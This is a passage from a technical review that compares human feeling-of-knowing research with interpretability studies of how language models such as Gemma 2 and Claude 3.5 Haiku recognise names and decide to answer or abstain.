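| 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | −2.4 |

Recalling more fragments always raises the feeling-of-knowing judgment. At an accuracy of 0.8, more fragments also improve recognition, so a higher judgment predicts success. At 0.2, they make recognition worse, so a higher judgment predicts failure. The relationship reverses at 0.5, where the number of fragments doesn't affect recognition.

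The results were close to this. For questions that drew mostly right answers, the mean gamma between judgment and recognition was 0.69. For deceptive questions it was −0.05, which is almost no relationship. When students were confident about deceptive questions, their judgments averaged 94%, but they recognized only about 31% of the answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The contrast remained when Koriat included only questions that a student had left blank, with gammas of 0.50 and −0.05. Students had no written answer to match their judgments to on these questions, so this result also answers the worry about the letter experiments.

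In a second experiment, 30 other students had five seconds to judge each question, without deliberately searching for the answer. The recognition test had two options. Koriat chose mostly-right and deceptive questions that were about equally likely to draw an answer, and added a set that drew very few answers, right or wrong. The table leaves out the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

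| Type of question | Mean judgment | Recognized | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right answers | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Deceptive | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students were equally confident about the mostly-right and the deceptive questions, and for deceptive questions the relationship between judgment and recognition was negative this time. Koriat had expected a negative relationship in the first experiment too. It may not have appeared there because students had more time to consider what their fragments meant. Someone who has lived in Canberra, for example, has a lot of correct information about Australia's capital and good reason to be confident. Another possible reason is that the two-option test in the second experiment left more room to score below chance. Koriat changed the time limit and the test together, so we can't separate these explanations.

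So far, the fragments behind the unanswered questions have only been inferred from other people's answers. To look for them directly, Koriat gave 18 students 30 seconds per question to write down any letters, similar-sounding words or other clues that came to mind. When they could not answer, they wrote an average of 0.38 clues for both mostly-right and deceptive questions, and 0.17 for questions that drew few answers. The clues were more often correct for the mostly-right questions. Students' judgments averaged 70% when they had written a clue and 59% when they had not. The pattern fits the model, but the numbers are small. Either people cannot write down most of what influences their judgments, or much of the judgment comes from something else.

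People also seem to pay little attention to whether their fragments agree. In the five-second experiment, judgments on deceptive questions averaged 78% whether the question had drawn up to three different wrong answers or at least four. A system that abstains when it retrieves little would therefore work on most questions but fail on common misconceptions, where it would retrieve plenty and most of it would be wrong.

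### How familiarity opens the way to search

One of the deceptive questions asked which US state Yale University is in. It produced an illusion of knowing, a strong feeling of knowing with little knowledge behind it. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that none of the Israeli students asked gave the right answer, Connecticut, while 42% gave a wrong one, and that the wrong answers included at least nine states. Students who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right state at 45% on average, but only 8% did.

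Another group of students was asked which state the College of William and Mary is in. None of them gave an answer, and they correctly felt that they did not know. Both questions have the same 50 possible answers, and the students knew many state names. The difference seems to be that the students had heard of Yale, so they began to consider states that might be right.

This is the reasoning behind Koriat and Levy-Sadot's model, in which familiarity raises the feeling of knowing early on and also prompts a search. Whatever the search brings to mind raises the feeling further, and people may later reason about what they have found. If the question is unfamiliar, they search little, so the number of possible answers they could have thought of hardly affects the feeling.

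To test the model, they wrote sets of four questions that varied familiarity and accessibility separately. One set asked who composed and who choreographed *Swan Lake*, and who composed and who choreographed a little-known ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. Most people can think of more composers than choreographers. Across the 18 sets, people rated the familiarity of the familiar subjects 9.0 out of 10 and that of the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, people could list about seven members of the large categories and two of the small ones.

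Forty students tried to answer the questions and rated their chance of recognizing each answer among four options. The judgments below are approximate, calculated from the averages and test statistics that Koriat and Levy-Sadot report.

| Subject | Category | Mean judgment | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Large | 55% | 30.5% |
| Familiar | Small | 43% | 26.7% |
| Unfamiliar | Large | 34% | 20.8% |
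| Unfamiliar | Small | 32% | 32.4% |

A large category added about 12 points to the judgment when the subject was familiar and only about 2 when it was unfamiliar, as the model predicts. This increase is what we would expect if the students judged by how much came to mind. If they had reasoned about the odds, a large category would have made them less confident, because having more composers to choose from makes it harder to pick the right one.

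Students recalled slightly more correct answers to questions about familiar subjects and large categories, so their judgments might have reflected real knowledge. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore looked separately at the eight sets for which no student had recalled a correct answer, and found the same pattern.

The model also implies that an immediate judgment should depend mainly on familiarity, and that accessibility should matter once there has been time to search. In the next experiment, 60 students decided whether each question should count towards a bonus in a later two-option test. Half decided as soon as they had read the question, in 2.2 seconds on average, and half had to wait 10 seconds. The table shows how often they said yes.

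| Questions | Immediate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | 60.3% | 69.5% |
| Unfamiliar subject | 21.9% | 27.9% |
| Large category | 47.6% | 57.0% |
| Small category | 34.6% | 40.4% |

After a delay, category size again mattered more when the subject was familiar. In the immediate group, both familiarity and category size had effects, but the effect of category size did not reliably depend on familiarity. Koriat and Levy-Sadot take this as support for their view that familiarity comes first and search follows.

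The evidence for the sequence is weaker than it sounds. The result was significant in one group and not in the other, but that does not establish that the groups differ, and a direct test of the difference was not significant. The delayed group's result was also not significant when the analysis treated the questions, rather than the students, as the sample. The most awkward finding is that category size affected immediate judgments, which the model had not predicted. When Koriat and Levy-Sadot pushed 20 more students to answer even faster, in 1.7 seconds on average, the students still said yes to 55% of large-category questions and 48% of small-category ones.

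Their explanation is that some associations come to mind automatically while a person reads the question, before any deliberate search. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Response times give some reason to distinguish familiarity from accessibility. In the immediate group, students said yes faster when the subject was familiar (2.14 seconds compared with 2.39), whereas they tended to be slower to say either yes or no when the category was large.

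Schwartz and Smith (1997) taught people varying amounts about imaginary animals and counted how often the animals' names felt as if they were on the tip of the tongue. The amount of information mattered only when the cue was unfamiliar. This is the reverse of what Koriat and Levy-Sadot found, and they say the reason is unclear. The evidence that familiarity and accessibility both contribute to the feeling of knowing is much stronger than the evidence for the order in which they act.

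### The case for and against trace access

Hart proposed that people have a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored in memory. If so, they should not become more confident because they have recalled wrong letters, or just because a question is about composers instead of choreographers. Their judgments should also differ between questions that mostly draw right answers and deceptive ones, but students gave both an average judgment of 76%.

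A familiar background can also strengthen the feeling of knowing. In *Metamemory in a Familiar Place*, Hanczakowski, Zawadzka and colleagues had people learn pairs of words shown against background photographs. When people later failed to recall the second word of a pair, they were more confident that they would recognize it if the background was a photograph they had seen before, even one that had appeared with a different pair. They were more confident still if it was the pair's original photograph. Neither kind of background made their judgments more accurate. A photograph from another pair contains no information about the missing word, so a monitor that detected only that word should not respond to the photograph.

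Two findings do favour trace access. People give higher judgments after right answers than after wrong ones (95% compared with 84% in the first general-knowledge experiment), which suggests that they have some access to which answers are right. Nelson, Leonesio, Landwehr and Narens (1986) also found that people's own judgments predicted their recognition better than the group's average judgments did, so people must be using information specific to themselves. Koriat can explain both findings without a monitor. Right answers tend to come to mind faster, and people take speed as a sign that they know. The information specific to each person could just be the fragments that come to that person's mind.

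Defenders of trace access have a better reply to the deceptive questions. They can say that the monitor detects whatever a person has stored as the answer. If someone has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the monitor is working properly when it detects "Sydney", and the fault is in what the person learned. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment where students wrote down clues, Koriat also asked whether the option they chose in the recognition test was the answer they had been searching for. When students had recalled no answer to a deceptive question and then chose a wrong option, they said yes 54% of the time. In 19 cases across all types of question, students had written clues and then said yes about a wrong option. Their clues fitted that option better than the correct answer.

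But the reply weakens much of the appeal of trace access, which was that it easily explained why judgments are accurate. If a monitor responds just as strongly to false beliefs as to true ones, it is accurate only if most of what people have stored is true, and accessibility depends on the same condition. The reply also does not easily explain the Yale case. Students who had firmly learned the wrong state would presumably have named it, yet the ones who overestimated their chances so badly had no answer to give. It also does not explain why large categories or familiar photographs raise the judgment.

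These experiments show that people do not rely on trace access alone, but they cannot rule out a weak direct signal alongside the other cues. Koriat acknowledges that accessibility leaves much of the variation in judgments unexplained. A direct signal would also be hard to separate from ease of recall, because a well-learned answer probably comes to mind more easily. If people are more confident about well-learned answers, they may be detecting the strength of the memory or only noticing how quickly parts of it come back.

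## Model features that mark a name as known or unknown

Psychologists have to infer what a feeling of knowing rests on from experiments with primed words and recalled fragments, but researchers can look for the signal directly inside a language model. In a study first posted in November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found entity-recognition features in Gemma 2. Some are active on names the model can recall facts about, and others on names it can't. Studies from 2026 have since tested how much these features affect the model when it runs normally.

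### Finding the features

Ferrando and colleagues took the names of basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, with between 7,487 and 10,895 names of each type. They also collected facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams. The base model completed sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the rest.

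They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each name and used sparse autoencoders to split them into features. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

s_known = f_known − f_unknown

A feature's score as a detector of known names is f_known − f_unknown, where f_known is the share of known names on which the feature is active and f_unknown is the share of unknown names on which it is active. A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown names scores 0.75. The score for detecting unknown names is f_unknown − f_known.

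The researchers wanted features that worked for all four types of name, so they ranked each feature by its lowest score. Here are two imaginary features:

| Feature | Players | Movies | Cities | Songs | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

Feature A has the higher mean but is nearly useless for songs, so this rule selects B. The researchers also dropped any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, because such a feature would not be specific to names.

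In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The features that worked across all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers. By that point, the model has gathered the whole name into its last token, and the features can still influence the later attention heads that retrieve facts.

The top unknown-name feature is active on "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The words in the first two are all common, so the feature seems to respond to the combination. People failed to respond to the combination when Reder and Ritter switched the operators. But these names are hand-picked examples, and the features are less reliable across many names. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) report an AUROC of 0.87 for the known-name feature and 0.75 for the unknown-name feature on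 800 names that were not used to select the features.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The table shows how often each feature was active.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-name | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-name | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The pattern is in the right direction, but a system that abstained only when the unknown-name feature was active would have failed to abstain on nearly half the songs in either Gemma model. Some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons, which would make the features look less accurate than they are.

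A simpler explanation is that the features only track how predictable the text is, since a model can more easily guess the last word of a famous title. Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation between the features' activations and the probability the model had given each token, with a maximum of 0.067. However, a feature that is rarely active can't correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. If a feature is simply on or off, and on for a share p of tokens, the correlation is

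r = D√(p(1 − p))

where D is the difference in average predictability between the tokens where it is on and the rest, in standard deviations. The known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on 0.6% of tokens, so a correlation of 0.067 would mean a difference of nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The unknown-name feature's correlation was zero, so the check is more reassuring for that feature.

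### Steering and removing the features

To test whether the features affect abstention, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of each model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. They added a vector in the feature's direction, about twice as long as the residual stream vector, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-name feature raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for all four types of name, and the known-name feature lowered it only slightly.

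They also removed the unknown-name direction from the model. If y is the vector that some part of the model would add to the residual stream, and d is the direction scaled to length 1, the edited model adds

y_new = y − (y · d)d

so no part of the model can write anything along d. Refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the chat model needs the direction to abstain, which steering alone can't establish.

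The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the unknown-name feature still raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them, but steering with the known-name feature did not reduce refusals. The asymmetry in the 2B and Llama models is a problem for anyone hoping to use one feature to increase abstention and the other to reduce it.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before fine-tuning had taught it to refuse, yet their features still change refusals in the chat model. This suggests that fine-tuning made use of a distinction the base model already represented.

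### How the unknown-name feature hinders recall

To answer a question about a player, the model has to move facts from the name's last token to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues identified two heads in Gemma 2 2B that do this. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one brings over words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other brings over "NBA" and "basketball". Both pay more attention to names the model knows. The unknown-name feature could reduce that attention as follows:

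1. The feature is active in the vector at the name's last token.
2. A later head multiplies that vector by a matrix, W, to produce a key, k. It also produces a query, q, from the vector at the end of the prompt. The head's score for the name is q · k / √n, where n is the number of entries in each.
3. Adding αd to the name's vector changes its score by α(q · Wd) / √n, leaving aside the rescaling that the model does first. If this is negative, the score falls.
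4. The head turns its scores for all the tokens into weights that add up to 1. With a smaller weight on the name, it copies less information about the name to the end of the prompt.

Suppose the name has a score of 2 and ten other tokens each have a score of 0. The name's weight is then e² / (e² + 10), or 42%. If the feature lowers that score to 0, the name's weight falls to 1/11, or 9%, and the head copies about a fifth as much information from it as before.

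Ferrando and colleagues tested the idea by steering the name's last token and measuring attention in the later heads. They used a steering strength of 20 in Llama and 100 in the Gemma models, compared with 400 or more in the refusal experiments. The unknown-name feature lowered attention even to famous names, and the known-name feature raised attention to unknown ones. The table shows how often each feature had a significantly larger effect than one of ten random features.

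| Model | Known-name feature raises attention | Unknown-name feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The exception is the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 9B. The model's second-ranked unknown-name feature passed 9 of the 10 tests, so the feature that best detects unknown names may not be the one that most affects recall.

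Reduced attention explains why the model retrieves less, but not why it outputs "I don't know". It could still generate a plausible birthplace after retrieving few facts, so another mechanism must turn the lack of recognition into abstention.

This mechanism resembles human memory search, since people search little when a question is unfamiliar. In Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiment, having many possible answers in mind raised the feeling of knowing mainly when the subject was familiar. In both people and models, an early sign of familiarity affects how much they later recall.

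The comparison is looser for control. A person who gives up a search saves time, and can lower their criterion and try again. The model runs every attention head whatever the name is, so it saves no computation, and the feature only reduces what some heads retrieve. Nor is there evidence here of a criterion like those in Atkinson and Juola's model. The threshold for counting a feature as active is part of the autoencoder, a separate network. A better test of the parallel would use questions like Koriat and Levy-Sadot's. If the unknown-name feature works like a check before a search, the number of possible answers should affect the model's confidence more when the feature is inactive.

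### Effects at ordinary strengths

The refusal experiments added very large vectors, so they do not show whether the features matter in ordinary use. Che and Li examined this in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They first repeated the original steering, at a strength of 400, on 400 questions about unknown names, and abstentions rose from 33% to 79%. The original scoring method, which searched replies for stock phrases, would have put the second figure at 92%. Part of the near-100% refusal rate therefore seems to come from counting replies that were not abstentions.

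On 400 other questions, the unknown-name feature had a median value of 4.8 when left alone and never went above 31.7. The original steering raises it to about 118. Che and Li set it to fixed values at the name's last token only:

| Value of the feature | Abstentions |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value the steering reaches | 49.0% |

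The rise of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Even the extreme value added only 12 points, compared with 46 for the full steering. The main difference is that the full steering also edits the tokens after the name, so much of its effect probably comes from those tokens rather than from how the model represents the name.

Che and Li then paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. The model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown names. Copying the unknown-name feature's value from the unknown name to the known one reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 percentage points. Copying it in the other direction eliminated 7% of the difference. Copying the known-name feature's value had effects that were not much larger, and none of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

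This seems to contradict the finding that removing the unknown-name direction sharply cuts refusals, but the two edits differ greatly in scope. Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction from everything the model writes, while Che and Li changed one value at one token. Che and Li also tested a different direction, which governs refusals to follow instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-name direction may therefore matter at many places at once.

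The attention results are more reliable. Che and Li found that each unit of steering raises the unknown-name feature's value by about 0.28. A strength of 100 would therefore add about 28, which takes the feature to roughly the top of its natural range rather than several times beyond it. That is still far above the median of 4.8, where the effect on attention may be much smaller.

A single feature may also capture only part of how the model represents familiarity. Che and Li tested a broader direction, the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown name to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstentions, but the reverse edit eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%. So in Llama, adding this signal is nearly enough to produce abstention, but removing it at the edited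 token barely reduces abstention, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, found that a similar direction in Gemma-4-12B, a newer model, strongly affected refusals. Pushing the model towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous Polish athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish and mostly produced garbled text.

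The added vectors were much smaller than in the original steering. At strength α, each was α/√3840 times as long as the residual stream vector. This was about 13% at strength 8, which eliminated refusals, and 39% at strength 24, which made the model always refuse. However, Brzezinka edited every position, including the answer as the model wrote it, and calculated the direction from the same athletes used in the test. The experiment makes a general link between familiarity and refusal more likely, but it does not show that the model's own signal at the name normally controls the reply.

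Che and Li mention two other audits with discouraging results for single features. Galeone and colleagues (2026) found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the direction that steers refusals. Vicentino (2026) found that steering one feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration, and that removing several features increased hallucination.

### A familiar name or retrievable facts?

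Ferrando and colleagues interpret the features as a sign of whether the model can recall facts about a name. The features could instead reflect only how often the name appeared in its training data. The labelling rule can't distinguish these explanations, because the names a model knows two facts about are mostly names that appeared often in training. As Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, the rule can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. For example, a model could guess a song's genre from its title. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a model as recognizing someone only if it gives a correct, specific fact that it could not have guessed or taken from the prompt.

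Whichever interpretation is right, the features generally can't show whether the model knows the particular fact needed to answer a question. A language model processes text from left to right, so nothing after a name can affect the activations at the name. If a prompt begins with "Woody Allen", the features at "Allen" will be the same whether the rest of the prompt is about his best-known film or his parents' phone number. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature, active just before the answer, that predicts errors on particular questions.

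Other studies have defined familiarity without using the model's answers. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, compared real names with invented ones and counted how often samples of both appeared in the Pile, the text used to train the Pythia models. The median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name at most twice. Probes on the last token of a name distinguished real names from invented ones with AUROCs above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters, and worked best just before the middle layers. This replicates the main finding in another family of models with a better measure of exposure. But the real names came with facts in the training text, so the probes could have been detecting familiarity with the name or knowledge of those facts.

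In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Polish models, called Bielik, to identify 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A probe at the end of the question distinguished famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. Since both groups are real, the probe was not just detecting odd-looking invented names.

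The models could identify an athlete as famous without being able to describe them correctly. From smallest to largest, the models gave five correct answers out of five for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes. Under a standard that allowed omissions, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Probes trained to predict which famous athletes a model would get right gave inconsistent results. The AUROC was 0.58 in the most evenly balanced comparison, which used the smallest model. The highest AUROC was 0.93, in the largest model, but that comparison included only nine athletes the model got wrong.

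This favours familiarity, because the signal was almost perfect even in a model that was usually wrong, but it isn't decisive. A model that correctly identifies a footballer and then invents a championship has some knowledge of the player, and might well pass Ferrando and colleagues' two-fact rule. The probes also read the end of the question, so they may not use the same information as features at the name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) likewise argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. On that view, recalling something false could look much like recalling something true, as it does in people who are sure that Sydney is Australia's capital.

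The probes in the Bielik study also distinguished obscure athletes from invented ones, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91, although the models had presumably learned almost nothing about either group. The probes may have detected slight familiarity with the obscure names or unusual spellings in the invented ones. Models can also mistake invented names for real ones. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to recognize a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. A plausible combination of common name parts may be enough to make a name seem familiar.

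More exposure seems to strengthen the signal. In the study that included Gemma-4-12B, Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish names, ranging from obscure to famous, and measured the correlation between a probe's familiarity score and their page views on Polish Wikipedia. It was 0.19 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for a version trained further on Polish text. For another model, the same kind of training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. But Polish text contains facts about Polish people as well as their names, so further training would have increased exposure to both.

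Che and Li asked about the same 500 things under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. The common names raised the known-name feature's value and made answers 11.2 points more accurate. Copying the whole vector from the common name to the rare one recovered 10.6 of those points, but copying only the known-name feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The feature evidently does not give the model access to the facts. It could still be a sign of access, because the common names were both more familiar and better at retrieving facts.

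To separate the two explanations, researchers need names for which familiarity and knowledge come apart:

| | Model can retrieve facts | Model cannot retrieve facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | LeBron James | An invented name repeated in thousands of uninformative sentences |
| **Unfamiliar name** | An invented name seen only in a few short biographies | Wilson Brown |

The existing studies mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right. Researchers could fill the other two cells by training a small model further on text they had written themselves. The uninformative sentences would serve the same purpose as Schunn and colleagues' blank trials, which made arithmetic problems familiar without showing students the answers. The short biographies would need enough different wordings for the model to learn the facts, and the researchers would need to confirm that it could answer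 questions about them.

If the known-name feature activated on the repeated names but not on those from the biographies, it would be tracking familiarity. The opposite result would support Ferrando and colleagues' interpretation. If it activated on both, the researchers could vary the number of repetitions and the number of facts separately to see which had more effect. The distinction matters for abstention because a familiarity signal would fail on names that are mentioned often but rarely described, and a model is most likely to seem knowledgeable about those names.

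## How recognizing a name switches off a default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, replies "I don't know" when it fails to recognize a name. They concluded that the chat format itself makes Haiku tend to decline to answer, and that recognizing a name counteracts this tendency.

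### What an attribution graph is

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influenced one another, and the output, while a model processed one prompt. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method. It has four steps:

1. Researchers train a separate network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's feed-forward networks using interpretable features. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features.
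2. For a given prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the real model and add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original.
3. They calculate how much each feature raises or lowers the others, and drop the features that contribute little to the output.
4. They sort related features into groups by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. To test it, the researchers change the features' values in Haiku itself and check whether the reply changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked.

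Ferrando and colleagues found that unknown-name features can reduce later heads' attention to a name. An attribution graph would miss this effect because it copies the model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed.

### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Without the chat format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asks in a chat which sport Batkin plays and requests a one-word answer, Haiku apologizes and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him.

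The graph for the first word of the apology has two competing paths. Sports features promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features are active in text where the assistant challenges a question's premise or says it has too little information.

Features that are active on chat prompts in general directly activate the "can't answer" features, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the refusal a default. "Unknown name" features also activate them. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both activate the "unknown name" features, so Haiku seems to treat a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise. The "unknown name" features are active on last names generally, and their label is based on this role in the graph.

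When the question is about Michael Jordan, his name activates features specific to him, and these activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. All of these features inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are weak or inactive on this prompt, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

A simple sum captures the main idea:

refusal signal = c + u − k

Here c is the contribution of the chat format, u that of the unknown-name features, and k the inhibition from recognizing the name. If Haiku declines whenever the signal c + u − k is larger than P, the strength of its best candidate answer, then it declines when k < c + u − P. This threshold on k works like the low criterion in Atkinson and Juola's model, below which people answer "no" without a search. Raising c would make Haiku decline more often for every name. People can move their criterion, but these experiments do not show whether Haiku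 can adjust its default similarly.

### Changing the features

Lindsey and colleagues strengthened or suppressed each group of features on both prompts. The table shows each change as a multiple of the features' ordinary activation, with a minus sign for a reversed effect.

| Prompt | Change | Most likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | Refusal 99.7% |
| Batkin | "Can't answer" × −10 | Chess 39% |
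| Batkin | "Known answer" × 5 | Chess 51%, tennis 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | "Unknown name" × −20 | Chess 88%, refusal 1% |
| Jordan | None | Basketball 99.9% |
| Jordan | "Can't answer" × 20 | Refusal 54%, basketball 34% |
| Jordan | "Known answer" × −20 | Words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified" 91% |
| Jordan | "Unknown name" × 20 | Basketball 99% |

Most of these results fit the graph. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt cut the activity of the other two groups to about a third or less of its original level, and Haiku picked a sport more or less at random. Suppressing the same features on the Jordan prompt produced words that suggest uncertainty.

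The simple sum does not predict the last row. Strengthening the unknown-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and strengthening them further broke the model before it produced a refusal. The "can't answer" features also stayed at about 8% of their level on the Batkin prompt. Yet suppressing the unknown-name features on the Batkin prompt almost eliminated the "can't answer" activity. Perhaps recognizing Jordan inhibits the "can't answer" features so strongly that even greatly strengthening the unknown-name features cannot activate them.

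In Gemma 2 2B, by contrast, the unknown-name feature affected refusals far more than the known-name feature did. But Ferrando and colleagues ran those tests on questions about unknown names, and it is much easier to push a model towards refusing those than towards refusing a question about Michael Jordan.

The size of the changes is a more general problem. Suppose that, on the Batkin prompt, c = 6, u = 4, k = 1 and P = 3. The refusal signal is 9, so the model declines. Setting u to zero would lower the signal to 5, and the model would still decline. Multiplying u by −20 would lower the signal to −75, and the model would answer. The large change shows that unknown-name features can influence the refusal, but in this example the refusal does not depend on them.

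Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed strong interventions to get interesting effects, which they take as a sign that their features capture only part of the mechanism. Che and Li's work on Gemma makes this concern more serious, because the unknown-name feature barely affected abstention when varied within its natural range. A similar test in Haiku would set the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt to the values they have on the Jordan prompt.

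### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to name one paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name one. None of the known-answer features from the Jordan prompt were active.

When the researchers activated those features at five times their ordinary strength, Haiku described Batson as a researcher in areas like computer science but still did not name a paper. At fifteen times the ordinary strength, it called him an American author and credited him with "The Batson Principle", a made-up work on business ethics.

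Haiku hallucinated without any intervention when asked about Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Strongly suppressing the known-answer and known-entity features eventually made Haiku decline. In declining, it asked which area of research the user meant and added that Karpathy had written numerous influential papers, but it did not admit ignorance.

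Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku recognized the name, and that this recognition weakened the refusal even though the model did not know the answer. Once Haiku was no longer refusing, a famous deep-learning paper was a reasonable guess for a deep-learning researcher. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains that such a "misfire" can happen when the model recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person.

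That description doesn't fit Karpathy well, because Haiku evidently associated him with deep learning. One recorded reply goes on to name a paper he did write, "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions". Haiku had apparently learned a correct answer but gave the more famous title first. If so, the known-answer features may have correctly signaled that an answer was available, and the mistake may have been in retrieving it. The example is good evidence that recognition can weaken a refusal before a false answer, but weaker evidence that the model misjudged what it knew.

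Errors of this kind may also be hard to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* describes fine-tuning a model to refuse 1,000 questions that it had answered falsely based on real associations with the subject. The model then refused only 33% of new questions of the same type. The paper attributes this to the model's internal states on these questions, which are specific to each subject and so share little that the model could learn to link with refusing.

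### How close is this to a human illusion of knowing?

In the closest human case, Koriat and Levy-Sadot's question about which state Yale University is in drew many wrong answers. The same question about the less familiar College of William and Mary drew none. Haiku responded to Karpathy's name much as people responded to Yale's, and to Batson's name much as they responded to William and Mary's. A familiar name seems to encourage both people and Haiku to answer even when they can't produce the right answer.

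The evidence for this pattern is very different in people and in language models. Psychologists made parts of a question more familiar without teaching people the answer, so they could attribute the change in people's judgments to familiarity. Comparing Karpathy with Batson doesn't isolate familiarity in this way, because Haiku also knows more about one than the other. However, Lindsey and colleagues could change the suspected signal directly, which psychologists cannot do. Their experiments are therefore better evidence about what the known-answer features do than about what activates them.

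The features may respond to the name itself, like cue familiarity, or to the facts the name brings up, like accessibility. If they respond to the facts, the Karpathy error would be more like answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Researchers could test this by asking Haiku both for Karpathy's field and for one of his papers. Features that track only the name should be about equally active for both questions, while features that track the answer should be more active for his field.

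The human studies also measured people's judgments of their own knowledge, but the Haiku study did not measure the model's. Students who couldn't name Yale's state still overestimated their chance of recognizing it, so the illusion was in their judgment. Nobody asked Haiku how likely it was to be right about Karpathy. The study examined what makes the model answer or decline, which is control in Nelson and Narens's sense, and we can only infer any judgment behind it.

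Lindsey and colleagues say the circuit could underlie a simple form of metacognition, but that the model might only be guessing, from the people or things in the question, what it is likely to know. People who rely on cue familiarity make much the same guess.

### Is refusal the default in other models?

Refusal does not appear to be the default in every chat model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. The model declined none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts and got about two-thirds of them wrong.

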